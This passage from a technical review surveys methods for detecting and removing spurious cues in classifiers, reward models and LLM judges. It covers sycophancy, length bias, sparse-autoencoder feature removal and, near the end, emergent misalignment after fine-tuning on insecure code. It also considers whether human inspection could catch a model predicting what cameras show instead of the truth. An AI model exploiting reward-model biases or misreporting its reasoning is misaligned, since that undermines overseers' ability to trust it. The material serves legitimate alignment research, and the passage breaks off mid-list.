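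| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

The old DeBERTa model recognised long correct answers only because it rewarded length, and its accuracy was close to chance once that preference was removed. The four newer models were biased against long answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected when training them not to favour length. Projection removed most of this bias in three of them but had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B.

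The penalty for hedging nearly disappeared in every model. Fein and colleagues also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They measured how well the preferred confidence level correlated with the model's ability to pick out the right answer. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it cut the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129, while removing half of the component left it at 0.353. So full erasure can destroy useful information when a model's confidence preferences already track its accuracy fairly well.

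These edits had little effect on general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, was 70.1% before the edits and between 69.3% and 70.1% after them.

### Why agreement with the user resists projection

Fein and colleagues also tested *sycophancy*, here meaning a preference for answers that agree with the user. They added a user's guess to each question, much as in the 1,000-question example. The reward models preferred the user's wrong answer 23.7% to 63.3% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without a guess.

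Projecting out the direction for agreement gave inconsistent results. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of agreement with wrong guesses from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also reduced the model's rate of accepting correct guesses on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. A developer who wants the model to ignore all guesses might accept that. On school mathematics, the AllenAI model did worse whether the aim was to ignore all guesses or only wrong ones. Its agreement with wrong guesses rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its acceptance of helpful ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

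Agreement is difficult to erase this way because it is good or bad depending on whether the user is right. A single direction for agreement contains both cases, so subtracting it cannot treat them differently. Fein and colleagues checked this by training linear classifiers to separate agreement with wrong guesses from agreement with right ones. The classifiers scored between 0.491 and 0.771, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers separating long from short answers scored between 0.837 and 1.000, and removing one direction cut their scores to between 0.509 and 0.770.

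Fein and colleagues class length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list as biases that a linear edit can reduce. They class sycophancy and a preference for the writing styles of particular language models as biases that resist it. These categories are based on what worked in practice, so a better set of response pairs or an edit at an earlier layer might still reduce the resistant biases.

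### Choosing edits from a list of known biases

Each edit in that study starts with a person choosing a bias and building response pairs for it. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of which known biases to correct. It starts with seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The developer supplies a way to measure each one in text, such as a word count. For most of them, the developer also supplies rewrites that increase or decrease the attribute.

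The method trains a small network on the reward model's activations so that one of its outputs, z_a, tracks each attribute a. It then calculates C_a = Cov(h, z_a), the direction in which the activations covary with that output, and edits the reward head:

w′ = w − λ(w·C_a)/(C_a·C_a)·C_a

Here λ is the strength of the edit. At λ = 1, the new score has zero covariance with z_a, so it no longer has a linear relationship with the attribute. This is the LEACE condition applied to the reward alone, and the attribute stays in the activations. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than two percentage points.

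For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they covary with the reward and how much their edits would change the reward, then combines up to four edits. This step uses the responses and their scores, but not labels of which responses people preferred.

Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. The gain on Arena-StyleConflict is the largest, but that benchmark contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. The two-point limit on ordinary data is better evidence that the edits did not simply replace one bias with its opposite.

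Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward model to train language models. Responses from Qwen3-4B averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model, and 285 after training with the edited one. A separate language model rated the responses from training with the edited reward model as better and less sycophantic than those from training with the original. This is compatible with the results of Fein and colleagues, because a general rating of sycophancy is a different test from whether a reward model favours a user's wrong answer to a specific question.

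Fein and colleagues' method requires knowing which bias to remove and having response pairs that isolate it. Liu and colleagues' method requires a list of possible biases and ways to measure them, but not knowledge of which ones matter in a new dataset. Neither method can correct a bias that nobody has listed, and automatic searches for reward-model biases are meant to find these. One example is a preference for particular models' writing styles, which Fein and colleagues found in all five of their reward models but which is not among the seven attributes.

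## Finding the cue from errors, clusters and text patterns

Reweighting and erasure both require someone to label the cue. A developer who has not noticed the cue can look for its effects on a model that has learned to use it. The model fails on conflict examples, may represent them differently from other examples with the same answer, and changes its answers when someone edits the cue out of the text.

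### Using errors in place of labels

In the 1,000-question example, a model that always copies the guess fails on exactly the 50 questions where the guess is wrong, so its errors are a complete list of the conflict examples. The developer can find them using only the answer key, without knowing that the prompts contain guesses.

Real models are less consistent. Suppose a first model gets 45 of the 50 conflict examples wrong, and 30 of the other 950 questions. If the developer gives every error a weight of 19, the conflict examples weigh 45 × 19 + 5 = 860 out of a total of 2,350, so their share of the training weight rises from 5% to about 37%. With cue labels, the developer could give that weight to all 50 conflict examples and no other questions, which would raise their share to 50%.

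The 30 other errors determine whether 37% is enough. Copying the guess now scores 63%. A model that reads the question still scores 80% if the extra weight falls evenly on questions it can and cannot answer. But the first model may have missed those 30 questions because they are hard, and a model that reads the question might miss all of them too. If it does, and gets 36 of the 45 weighted conflict examples right, it scores about 62%, slightly less than copying. The weight would have to exceed 26 before reading scored higher, whereas any weight above 4.75 was enough with cue labels.

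If the guess is right on all 1,000 questions, a model that always copies it makes no errors. A model that copies less consistently makes some errors, but all of them are on questions where the guess is right, so giving them more weight does not discourage copying. The error list is also useless if the first model has memorised the answers to the conflict examples.

### Training one network to fail

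In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found that a cue did harm only when it was easier to learn than the task. They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had the colour assigned to that digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. When the task was instead to name the colour, with the digit as the cue, the network scored 99.97%.

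The easy cue also came first. The loss on images that fitted the cue fell almost to zero before the loss on conflict examples began to fall. Nam and colleagues used this difference to train two networks at the same time:

1. The *biased* network concentrates on examples it already finds easy. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer and q controls the strength of the effect.
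2. The *debiased* network concentrates on examples the biased one finds hard. Each example has the weight L_B/(L_B + L_D), where L_B and L_D are the two networks' ordinary losses on it.

The first loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The biased network therefore learns the easy cue and largely ignores examples that contradict it. If its loss on a contradicting example is 3.0 and the debiased network's is 1.0, the example gets a weight of 0.75. An example that fits the cue, with losses of 0.1 and 0.9, gets a weight of 0.1.

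When 99.5% of the training images fitted the cue, this method raised accuracy on the unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which was given the cue labels, reached 59.7%. The gain depended on exaggerating the first network's bias. When 99% of the images fitted the cue, the method reached 74.0%, but with an ordinary loss for the first network it reached only 49.9%, no better than standard training.

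Nam and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some conflict examples exist. The developer must also believe that the unwanted cue is easier to learn than the task. If the task were easier, the first network would learn the task, and its errors would be little help in identifying the cue.

### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the paired networks with two ordinary training runs. The first trains a standard model for a limited number of passes over the training data. The second trains the final model on the same data, but with a fixed number of copies of each example the first model got wrong.

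The first run has to stop at the right time. On the bird photographs, the method worked well when the first run lasted 40 to 60 passes over the data, and worse when it was shorter or longer. With too little training the model makes errors of every kind, and with too much it has memorised the exceptions.

Liu and colleagues checked the first model's list of photographs against the group labels. The list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These made up only 19.1% of the list, but that was 16 times their share of the training data. The list also contained many waterbirds on water, for which the background is a correct cue. Removing these lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Including them probably helped because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data.

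Replacing each listed photograph with another from the same group barely changed accuracy, which was still 86%. So the list works mainly as an estimate of which groups need more weight. It was a much poorer estimate on MultiNLI, where the group with the lowest accuracy made up 2.2% of the list, compared with 1.0% of the training data.

The method does not need cue labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them in the validation data to choose the number of passes and the weight. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the birds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. *Learning from Failure* did worse when tuned the same way, at 44.1% on the birds and 24.4% on CelebA.

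*Just Train Twice* needs few labels. It still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation photographs of birds, though only 76.0% with half as many. But a developer who can label photographs by background already knows that the background is the cue, so the method used this way saves labelling work but doesn't discover the cue. *Change is Hard* partly avoids this problem by choosing the settings by accuracy on the worst answer class.

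### Clusters in the model's representations

A developer can look at how a model represents its examples without waiting for an error. GEORGE, a 2020 method by Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, trains a standard classifier, clusters its internal representations, and uses the clusters as the groups in group DRO. If the classifier relies on the background, for example, waterbirds on land may form a cluster separate from the other waterbirds.

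The clusters are only numbered, as Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK*, so the developer learns which examples belong together but not what they have in common. A cluster might reflect the background, the species or the quality of the photograph. Small groups are also hard to find this way. In the 1,000-question example, a cluster for one combination of answer and wrong guess would have about four members.

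Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use a more specific pattern. They assume that the model represents the cue more strongly than the property it is supposed to use, so a conflict example should lie closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of its own.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of each representation is the cue, with a value of 2 or −2, and the second is the correct answer, 1 or −1. The two agree in sign in 95% of examples. The centre of the positive class is then (1.8, 1) and that of the negative class is (−1.8, −1). A positive conflict example lies at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.44 from its own centre and 4.04 from the negative centre, so it looks like a negative example.

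Li and colleagues turn this into four steps:

1. Split each class into examples that lie nearest to their own class's centre and examples that lie nearer to another.
2. Average the two parts separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages. In the simple case, these are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and the midpoint is (0, 1), where the cue has cancelled out.
3. Learn to rescale each coordinate so that all examples in a class move towards its midpoint. This shrinks the cue's coordinate and preserves the one for the answer.
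4. Retrain the last layer on the rescaled representations, drawing equally from the two parts.

They also prove that, in a simplified model like this one, the split is exact when (2ρ − 1)B² > 1, where B is the strength of the cue relative to the answer and ρ is the share of examples in which the two agree. At 95% agreement, the cue needs to be only about 5% stronger than the answer, but at 60% it must be more than 2.2 times as strong. Li and colleagues therefore warn that the method may not work on weaker cues.

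The table compares worst-group accuracy in percent. The results for *Let Samples Speak* come from its own paper, and the rest come from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Cue labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Validation | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| *Learning from Failure* | Validation | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| *Just Train Twice* | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
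| *Let Samples Speak* | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

*Let Samples Speak* has about the same average as group DRO, 82.0%, but only because of its result on CivilComments. It scores lower than group DRO on the other three datasets. Its result on the birds may also be partly due to the data, because Li and colleagues learned the rescaling from the validation photographs, and Sagawa and colleagues had built that set with each kind of bird spread equally over the two backgrounds. But the split clearly matters too, since replacing the two parts with random examples when learning the rescaling gave only 74.0% on the birds.

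The method also helped on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays that the classifier had to label as ill or healthy. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 60.4% for *Just Train Twice* and 74.5% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. Heat maps highlighted medical devices in the images for the original classifier and clinically relevant areas for the corrected one. So a person could recognise the cue, but only by inspecting the images after the correction.

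### Writing the cue as a test

With text, a developer can often get a description of the cue directly. In UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, each suspected cue is a line of code that returns true or false for any input. For example, one test checks whether the second sentence of a pair contains a negation. They applied the method to MultiNLI in four stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches from 5,000 training examples without their answers. It proposes surface patterns that recur and writes a test for each. This produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after a second model had checked the code and the program had merged near-duplicates.
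2. Statistics select patterns that predict an answer. The *odds ratio* divides the odds of an answer when the pattern is present by its odds when the pattern is absent. It must be at least 1.5 and statistically significant, both in the main data and in a held-out part. The ten highest-scoring patterns went on to the next stage.
3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and the second model judges the correct answer without seeing the original one. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated answer by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.
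4. The surviving tests sort the training data into groups by pattern and answer. Any method that needs group labels can then use them, including Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups.

The third stage is the important addition, because a pattern can predict the answer in the data without affecting the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two small, older language models, BERT, which relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, which relied on six. The largest effect came from sentence pairs that shared more than two words. Removing this overlap lowered the probability of "the second sentence follows from the first" by 15.0 points.

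The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed the test on both models. It combined "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that the models do not use the pattern, but the models may well use it, and a larger sample might have shown this. The test had only 27 edited examples, and removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, slightly more than for two of the patterns that passed on BERT.

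A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits left the correct answer unchanged. But a test can still be too narrow. In one of Ravuru and Srivastava's published examples, the edit replaces "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the code counts the negation as removed. If the classifier also reacts to "cannot", the measured effect is too small.

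### Whether the discovered groups help

To test whether the discovered patterns were useful, Ravuru and Srivastava evaluated the corrected classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap in which the second sentence often does not follow from the first. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. These gains came from a *product of experts*, which trains the main classifier together with a small model whose only input is which patterns are present, so that learning those patterns helps the main classifier less. Retraining only the last layer did not help on this task.

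*Just Train Twice*, which needs no groups, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 58.2% but lowered RoBERTa's to 72.5%. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their CivilComments tests because BERT made too few errors, about 3%. Liu and colleagues had made it work on that dataset, so the problem does not always occur. But it points to a general weakness of relying on errors, since a better model makes fewer of them, and those that remain may reflect the difficulty of the examples more than the cue.

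On CivilComments, retraining the last layer worked best. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. These results match the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with groups labelled by hand. Six of the ten discovered patterns contained words for groups of people, and together they covered all of the dataset's eight labelled identities except "male" and "female".

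A simpler search did nearly as well. Single words that passed the same statistical filter gave 68.2% for BERT. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the product of experts instead, groups based on unfiltered single words beat UNMASK's groups, 69.3% to 66.0%. How much a discovered cue helps therefore depends on how the developer uses it.

The method tested eight patterns in one collection of film reviews and five in another, where the task was to tell positive from negative, and found none that the classifier exploited. Words such as "terrible" strongly predicted the answer, but removing them hardly changed the classifier's output. This makes sense because each edit had to keep the review's meaning, so other words still expressed the opinion. Ravuru and Srivastava think the method was right not to flag such words, since they are part of what the task measures.

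The same reasoning is harder to apply to one of their findings on CivilComments. The pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points. But an insult is often a good reason to call a comment toxic. The edits can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

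### Searching for biases in language models that act as judges

Developers often use language models to judge text. Automatic searches look for biases in these judges beyond known lists such as the seven attributes in *BIASREDUCER*.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, search for biases in models that choose between two responses and explain their choice. They begin with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer responses, and repeat the following steps up to four times:

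1. A stronger "teacher" model rewrites the worse response in each pair to appeal to one of the known biases, while trying not to make it correct.
2. The judge chooses between the responses. When it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more detail.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher rewrites the worse responses in a second dataset to appeal to each new candidate. If the judge then makes more errors than before, the candidate joins the list.

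Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven models. These included overvaluing new or unusual information and preferring answers that match a source's wording exactly. Rewrites based on these biases raised the error rate on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with objectively correct answers, by 6.9 points on average.

Any increase in errors was enough for a candidate to pass, so the number of biases is less informative than it looks. The model with 48 biases was also the smallest, and some of its biases could be noise because it was wrong 48.6% of the time before the rewriting, which is close to guessing.

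On RewardBench, the dataset used for the search, the rewrites raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten responses to their original length. Much of the increase may therefore come from the old preference for long responses, although cutting a response can also remove the part that triggered the new bias.

To reduce the biases, they applied the same kind of rewriting to a preference dataset, then trained two judges to prefer the better response even when the worse one appealed to a discovered bias.

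| Judge | Errors before training | After training on the original data | After training on the rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5% | 23.2% | 20.3% |

Training on the original data made both judges worse. The rewritten data gave clearly better results, but the improvement over no training was only about one point and varied by subject. Mistral's errors on reasoning fell from 10.9% to 5.1%, while its errors on safety rose from 13.6% to 20.2%. The test was again RewardBench, so it is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to other data.

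### Explaining the scores of a reward model

A reward model gives only a score, with no explanation to analyse. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model to suggest explanations. The language model is given a prompt and two responses, and told which one the reward model scored higher. It then describes behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

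He and colleagues checked each suggestion with two edits. Adding the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. They then trained the explainer to prefer suggestions that passed both checks.

The share of suggestions that passed both checks rose from between 25% and 40% before this training to between 38% and 48% after it, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The test is fairly lenient because it counts any change in the right direction. If irrelevant edits moved each score up or down at random, a quarter of them would pass.

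From 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious habits. The model tended to reward:

- padding that repeats the same content;
- polished or technical wording;
- restating the user's situation;
- adding related topics the user did not ask about;
- assertive wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

Several of these resemble verbosity, confidence and other attributes on the earlier list. Others, including the unrequested topics, are more specific than anything on it. The last two also show why a person needs to review the results, because a precise statement of uncertainty is valuable when accurate.

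For the retraining, He and colleagues inserted these habits into the worse response of each pair and left the better one unchanged. They compared this with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives scores on two tests of resistance to misleading features, where higher is better.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 62.6 |
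| | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 |
| | Targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| | Targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| | Targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 |

Retraining on the findings helped the first two models. Ordinary data produced more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench, but the targeted examples produced most of the gain on JudgeBiasBench. The newer Skywork model improved by only about one point on either test, and targeted data was barely better than ordinary data. General accuracy on JudgeBench changed by less than two points in all three models.

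### From a name to a removal method

These searches often pass a named cue to an existing method. UNMASK supplies groups for retraining the last layer. BiasScope and RewardExplainer supply descriptions from which a language model can write conflict examples. The methods based on errors and clusters correct the model without naming a cue, which is convenient but means no one can review the cue and object to the correction. For instance, *Just Train Twice* gives extra weight to mislabeled examples, because a good first model's correct predictions on them are counted as errors.

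Naming the cue helps most when the training data contains no conflict examples. If the guess is right in all 1,000 questions, errors don't help identify it as a cue, and there are no conflict examples to form a separate cluster. A language model can still detect from the prompts that every one contains a guess, and deleting the guesses will show whether the trained model depends on them. A script can then insert wrong guesses to create the missing conflict examples.

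UNMASK would need some changes to do this. Its optional filter discards any pattern present in more than 90% of the examples with a given answer, on the assumption that such a pattern is part of the answer's definition. Even in the original example, a guess of "B" accompanies 95% of the questions whose answer is B, so the filter would remove the cue the developer needs to find. Even without the filter, a later screening step needs examples in which the pattern and the answer don't match, and there are none when the guess is always right.

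The way a cue is described limits which cues a search can find. A line of code can count words or detect a phrase, but Ravuru and Srivastava note that it cannot capture a topic or a style. Descriptions in ordinary language cover more, but they rely on another model to make the edits and on a person to judge whether the edits changed anything else. Some cues that are hard to describe in code or ordinary language may still be visible as features inside the model.

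## Finding the cue among the model's internal features

Copying a guess and reading a question are different computations, so they should look different inside the model even if the guess is right for all 1,000 questions. If developers can work out what each part of the computation responds to, they can remove the parts that should not affect the answer.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

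The individual units of a network are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations in terms of a much larger set of *features*, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable property. It expresses an activation x as

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction of length 1, each f(x) is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant. The error ε(x) is the part of x that the features do not reproduce. Training reduces the error while penalising the sum of the feature strengths. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any one input, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse.

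Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two directions can reproduce it with strengths of 3 and 4, which sum to 7. The third can reproduce it alone with a strength of 5, so the penalty is lower when only the third is used. If the model represents a female pronoun as (3, 4), the third direction is a dedicated feature for that pronoun.

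This training requires no labels. The features come without names, and a person works out what each one means by reading the texts that activate it most.

### Removing features with SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to correct a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
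2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still removed.

The first step estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if a feature were set to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues used gradients. If a feature has a strength of 2 and the gradient of the loss is −0.3, setting the feature to zero changes the loss by about −0.3 × (0 − 2) = 0.6. The classifier would do worse without this feature, so the feature goes on the list for inspection. For more accuracy, they averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength.

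They tested SHIFT on telling professors from nurses in short professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it had no conflict examples. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows how often each classifier's output matched the person's profession, and how often it matched their gender, on the test data, in percent.

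| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced labelled data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced labelled data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

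The original classifier had mostly learned to recognise gender. SHIFT reduced its accuracy on gender almost to chance, and retraining raised its accuracy on profession to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining on biased data is normally harmful, but here the classifier could no longer learn from the main gender features.

Sparse features were essential to this result. When Marks and colleagues tried the method with neurons, the network's own units, they could interpret almost none of them, so they abandoned the attempt. Even choosing the neurons with labelled conflict examples worked much less well.

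### What a person still had to judge

The first step produced 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant because they were related to gender. For example, some promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The algorithm found the features the classifier relied on, and their meaning revealed the cue, so nobody had to specify gender in advance.

A person still had to work out what each feature responded to and decide that gender should not count as evidence of profession. The researchers had built the dataset around gender, so the test does not show how reliably someone would spot an unexpected cue.

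To interpret the features, they looked at passages from the Pile, a large general text collection. One critic objected that the Pile contains the missing combinations, such as female professors, and so gives the inspector information that the training data lacks. Marks replied that the biographies alone would probably have been enough to interpret the features. An inspector using only the biographies could not rule out that a feature responds to female pronouns only when those pronouns refer to nurses, but he thought this hypothesis strange. He acknowledged that such ambiguities could be more serious with larger models and subtler behaviour.

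The method also cannot remove what the autoencoder misses. The error term in these autoencoders accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and people cannot interpret it as features.

### Whether recognising words was enough

Other researchers later argued that the biography test was too easy. A language model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, before any layer has combined information from different words. Ten of the 55 removed features came from this stage. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession overall and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the full method's results without retraining. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% on the worst group.

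They also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data and trained a new classifier on an early layer of the same model. Without an autoencoder, this classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group. On the later layer used in the original experiment, accuracy was 86.5%.

This is a strong objection to treating the test as proof that sparse autoencoders can isolate abstract concepts, because a feature that recognises "she" is enough to do well on it. However, deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the cue, and SHIFT's first two steps can reveal this. The critics concluded that the dataset was a poor test rather than that SHIFT was a bad method. They suggested trying SHIFT on harder distinctions, such as whether a reward model favours correct answers or answers that agree with the user.

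In the 1,000-question example, a feature that responds to "I think the answer is" would similarly reveal the cue, and a developer could then delete the phrase. SHIFT would be more useful for a cue with no fixed wording, such as a user's apparent expertise.

### A language model as the judge

Inspecting 67 features by hand is feasible, but a larger model might have thousands that matter. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to inspect features instead of a person. They gave Claude the five passages that most activated each feature and the five tokens the feature most promoted. Claude rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the feature was related to each concept, such as gender or profession.

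The judge often gave a 0 to features that were related to the concept, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any score of 1 or more as a connection. They also labelled 60 examples by hand and used the judge's disagreements with those labels to improve its prompt. The judge's agreement with the human labels was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate agreement on fairly simple concepts, and it may overstate the judge's reliability if the same 60 examples were used to both tune and test the prompt.

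Their aim was to compare autoencoders, so they turned the result into a score:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

The original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues suggested a faster version that skips the judge and selects features using a classifier trained to recognise the unwanted cue. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81. The faster version needs labels for the cue, so it tests whether an autoencoder can isolate a cue that is already known, not whether anyone could discover one.

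The score has since turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested it on artificial activations built from known features, which allowed him to construct a perfect autoencoder. The perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones when ten features were removed, the usual setting. When 50 or more were removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse. On a real language model, the score also fell during training for two of four autoencoders, even with ten features removed.

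Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score. A developer cannot use it to choose an autoencoder for SHIFT, but SHIFT itself could still work, because a person could recognise and remove the right features.

### Features that only accompany reasoning

Word-level features are a more serious worry when the developer wants to remove a reasoning strategy. Text in which a model reasons step by step contains characteristic words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature may respond to those words without representing the reasoning.

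In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This significantly increased the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Some increases were small, but in the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase.

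Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, looked for counterexamples for the features that did not respond to inserted words. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the feature stopped responding. None of the 248 features tested this way passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test was strict because the search could run for ten rounds, and a feature with some exceptions might still be useful.

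Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty contributes to the problem. Suppose the penalty reduces every feature's strength by 0.2 and sets any feature weaker than that to zero. A word that always appears as a signal of strength 1 in one direction keeps a strength of 0.8. If the rest of the reasoning has the same vector length but is spread evenly over 100 directions, each has a strength of only 0.1, and all of them are set to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised autoencoder.

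A developer who removes a supposed "guess and check" feature may therefore remove only the phrase "let's try". The strategy could still be present in a combination of many features, a possibility Ma and colleagues did not rule out.

### When the wanted and unwanted features are too similar

Marks thinks the human inspection in SHIFT could fail even if an autoencoder separated everything perfectly. If the task were to distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that reports what smart humans believe, he expects the first step of SHIFT would mostly work but the human inspection would fail completely.

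A person identifies a feature by looking at the examples that activate it. On statements people can check, a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" are active on the same examples. The two may differ on other statements, but the person doesn't know which of those are true, so they can't tell which feature is which. Judging the model's features is therefore as hard as judging its answers.

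Some related features would be easier to recognise as suspicious, such as a feature for how smart the questioner is, if the classifier used it to choose its answer. Marks also suggests looking at how a feature interacts with others, since its role in the computation may be more informative than the texts that activate it.

Another suggestion is to focus on cases where bad reasoning must involve something conspicuous. Suppose a model should predict whether a vault is secure, but instead predicts whether the vault's cameras will show it as secure. The two predictions may match throughout training. But the second always depends on the cameras, so a person might notice camera-related features even if they couldn't check the model's answers.

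### Finding the cue in the change to the weights

A developer can also look inside a model by comparing its weights before and after fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to find an unwanted trait without labels. Its main example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

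Their method, GRASP, uses a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a compact matrix ΔW to add to it. We can write ΔW as a sum of simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far an input lies along the direction v and adds a proportional amount of the direction u to the output. The number σ sets the size of the effect. GRASP treats the largest part as the unwanted trait:

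1. Fine-tune the model normally.
2. At each place where LoRA changed the weights, record the directions u₁ and v₁ of the largest part.
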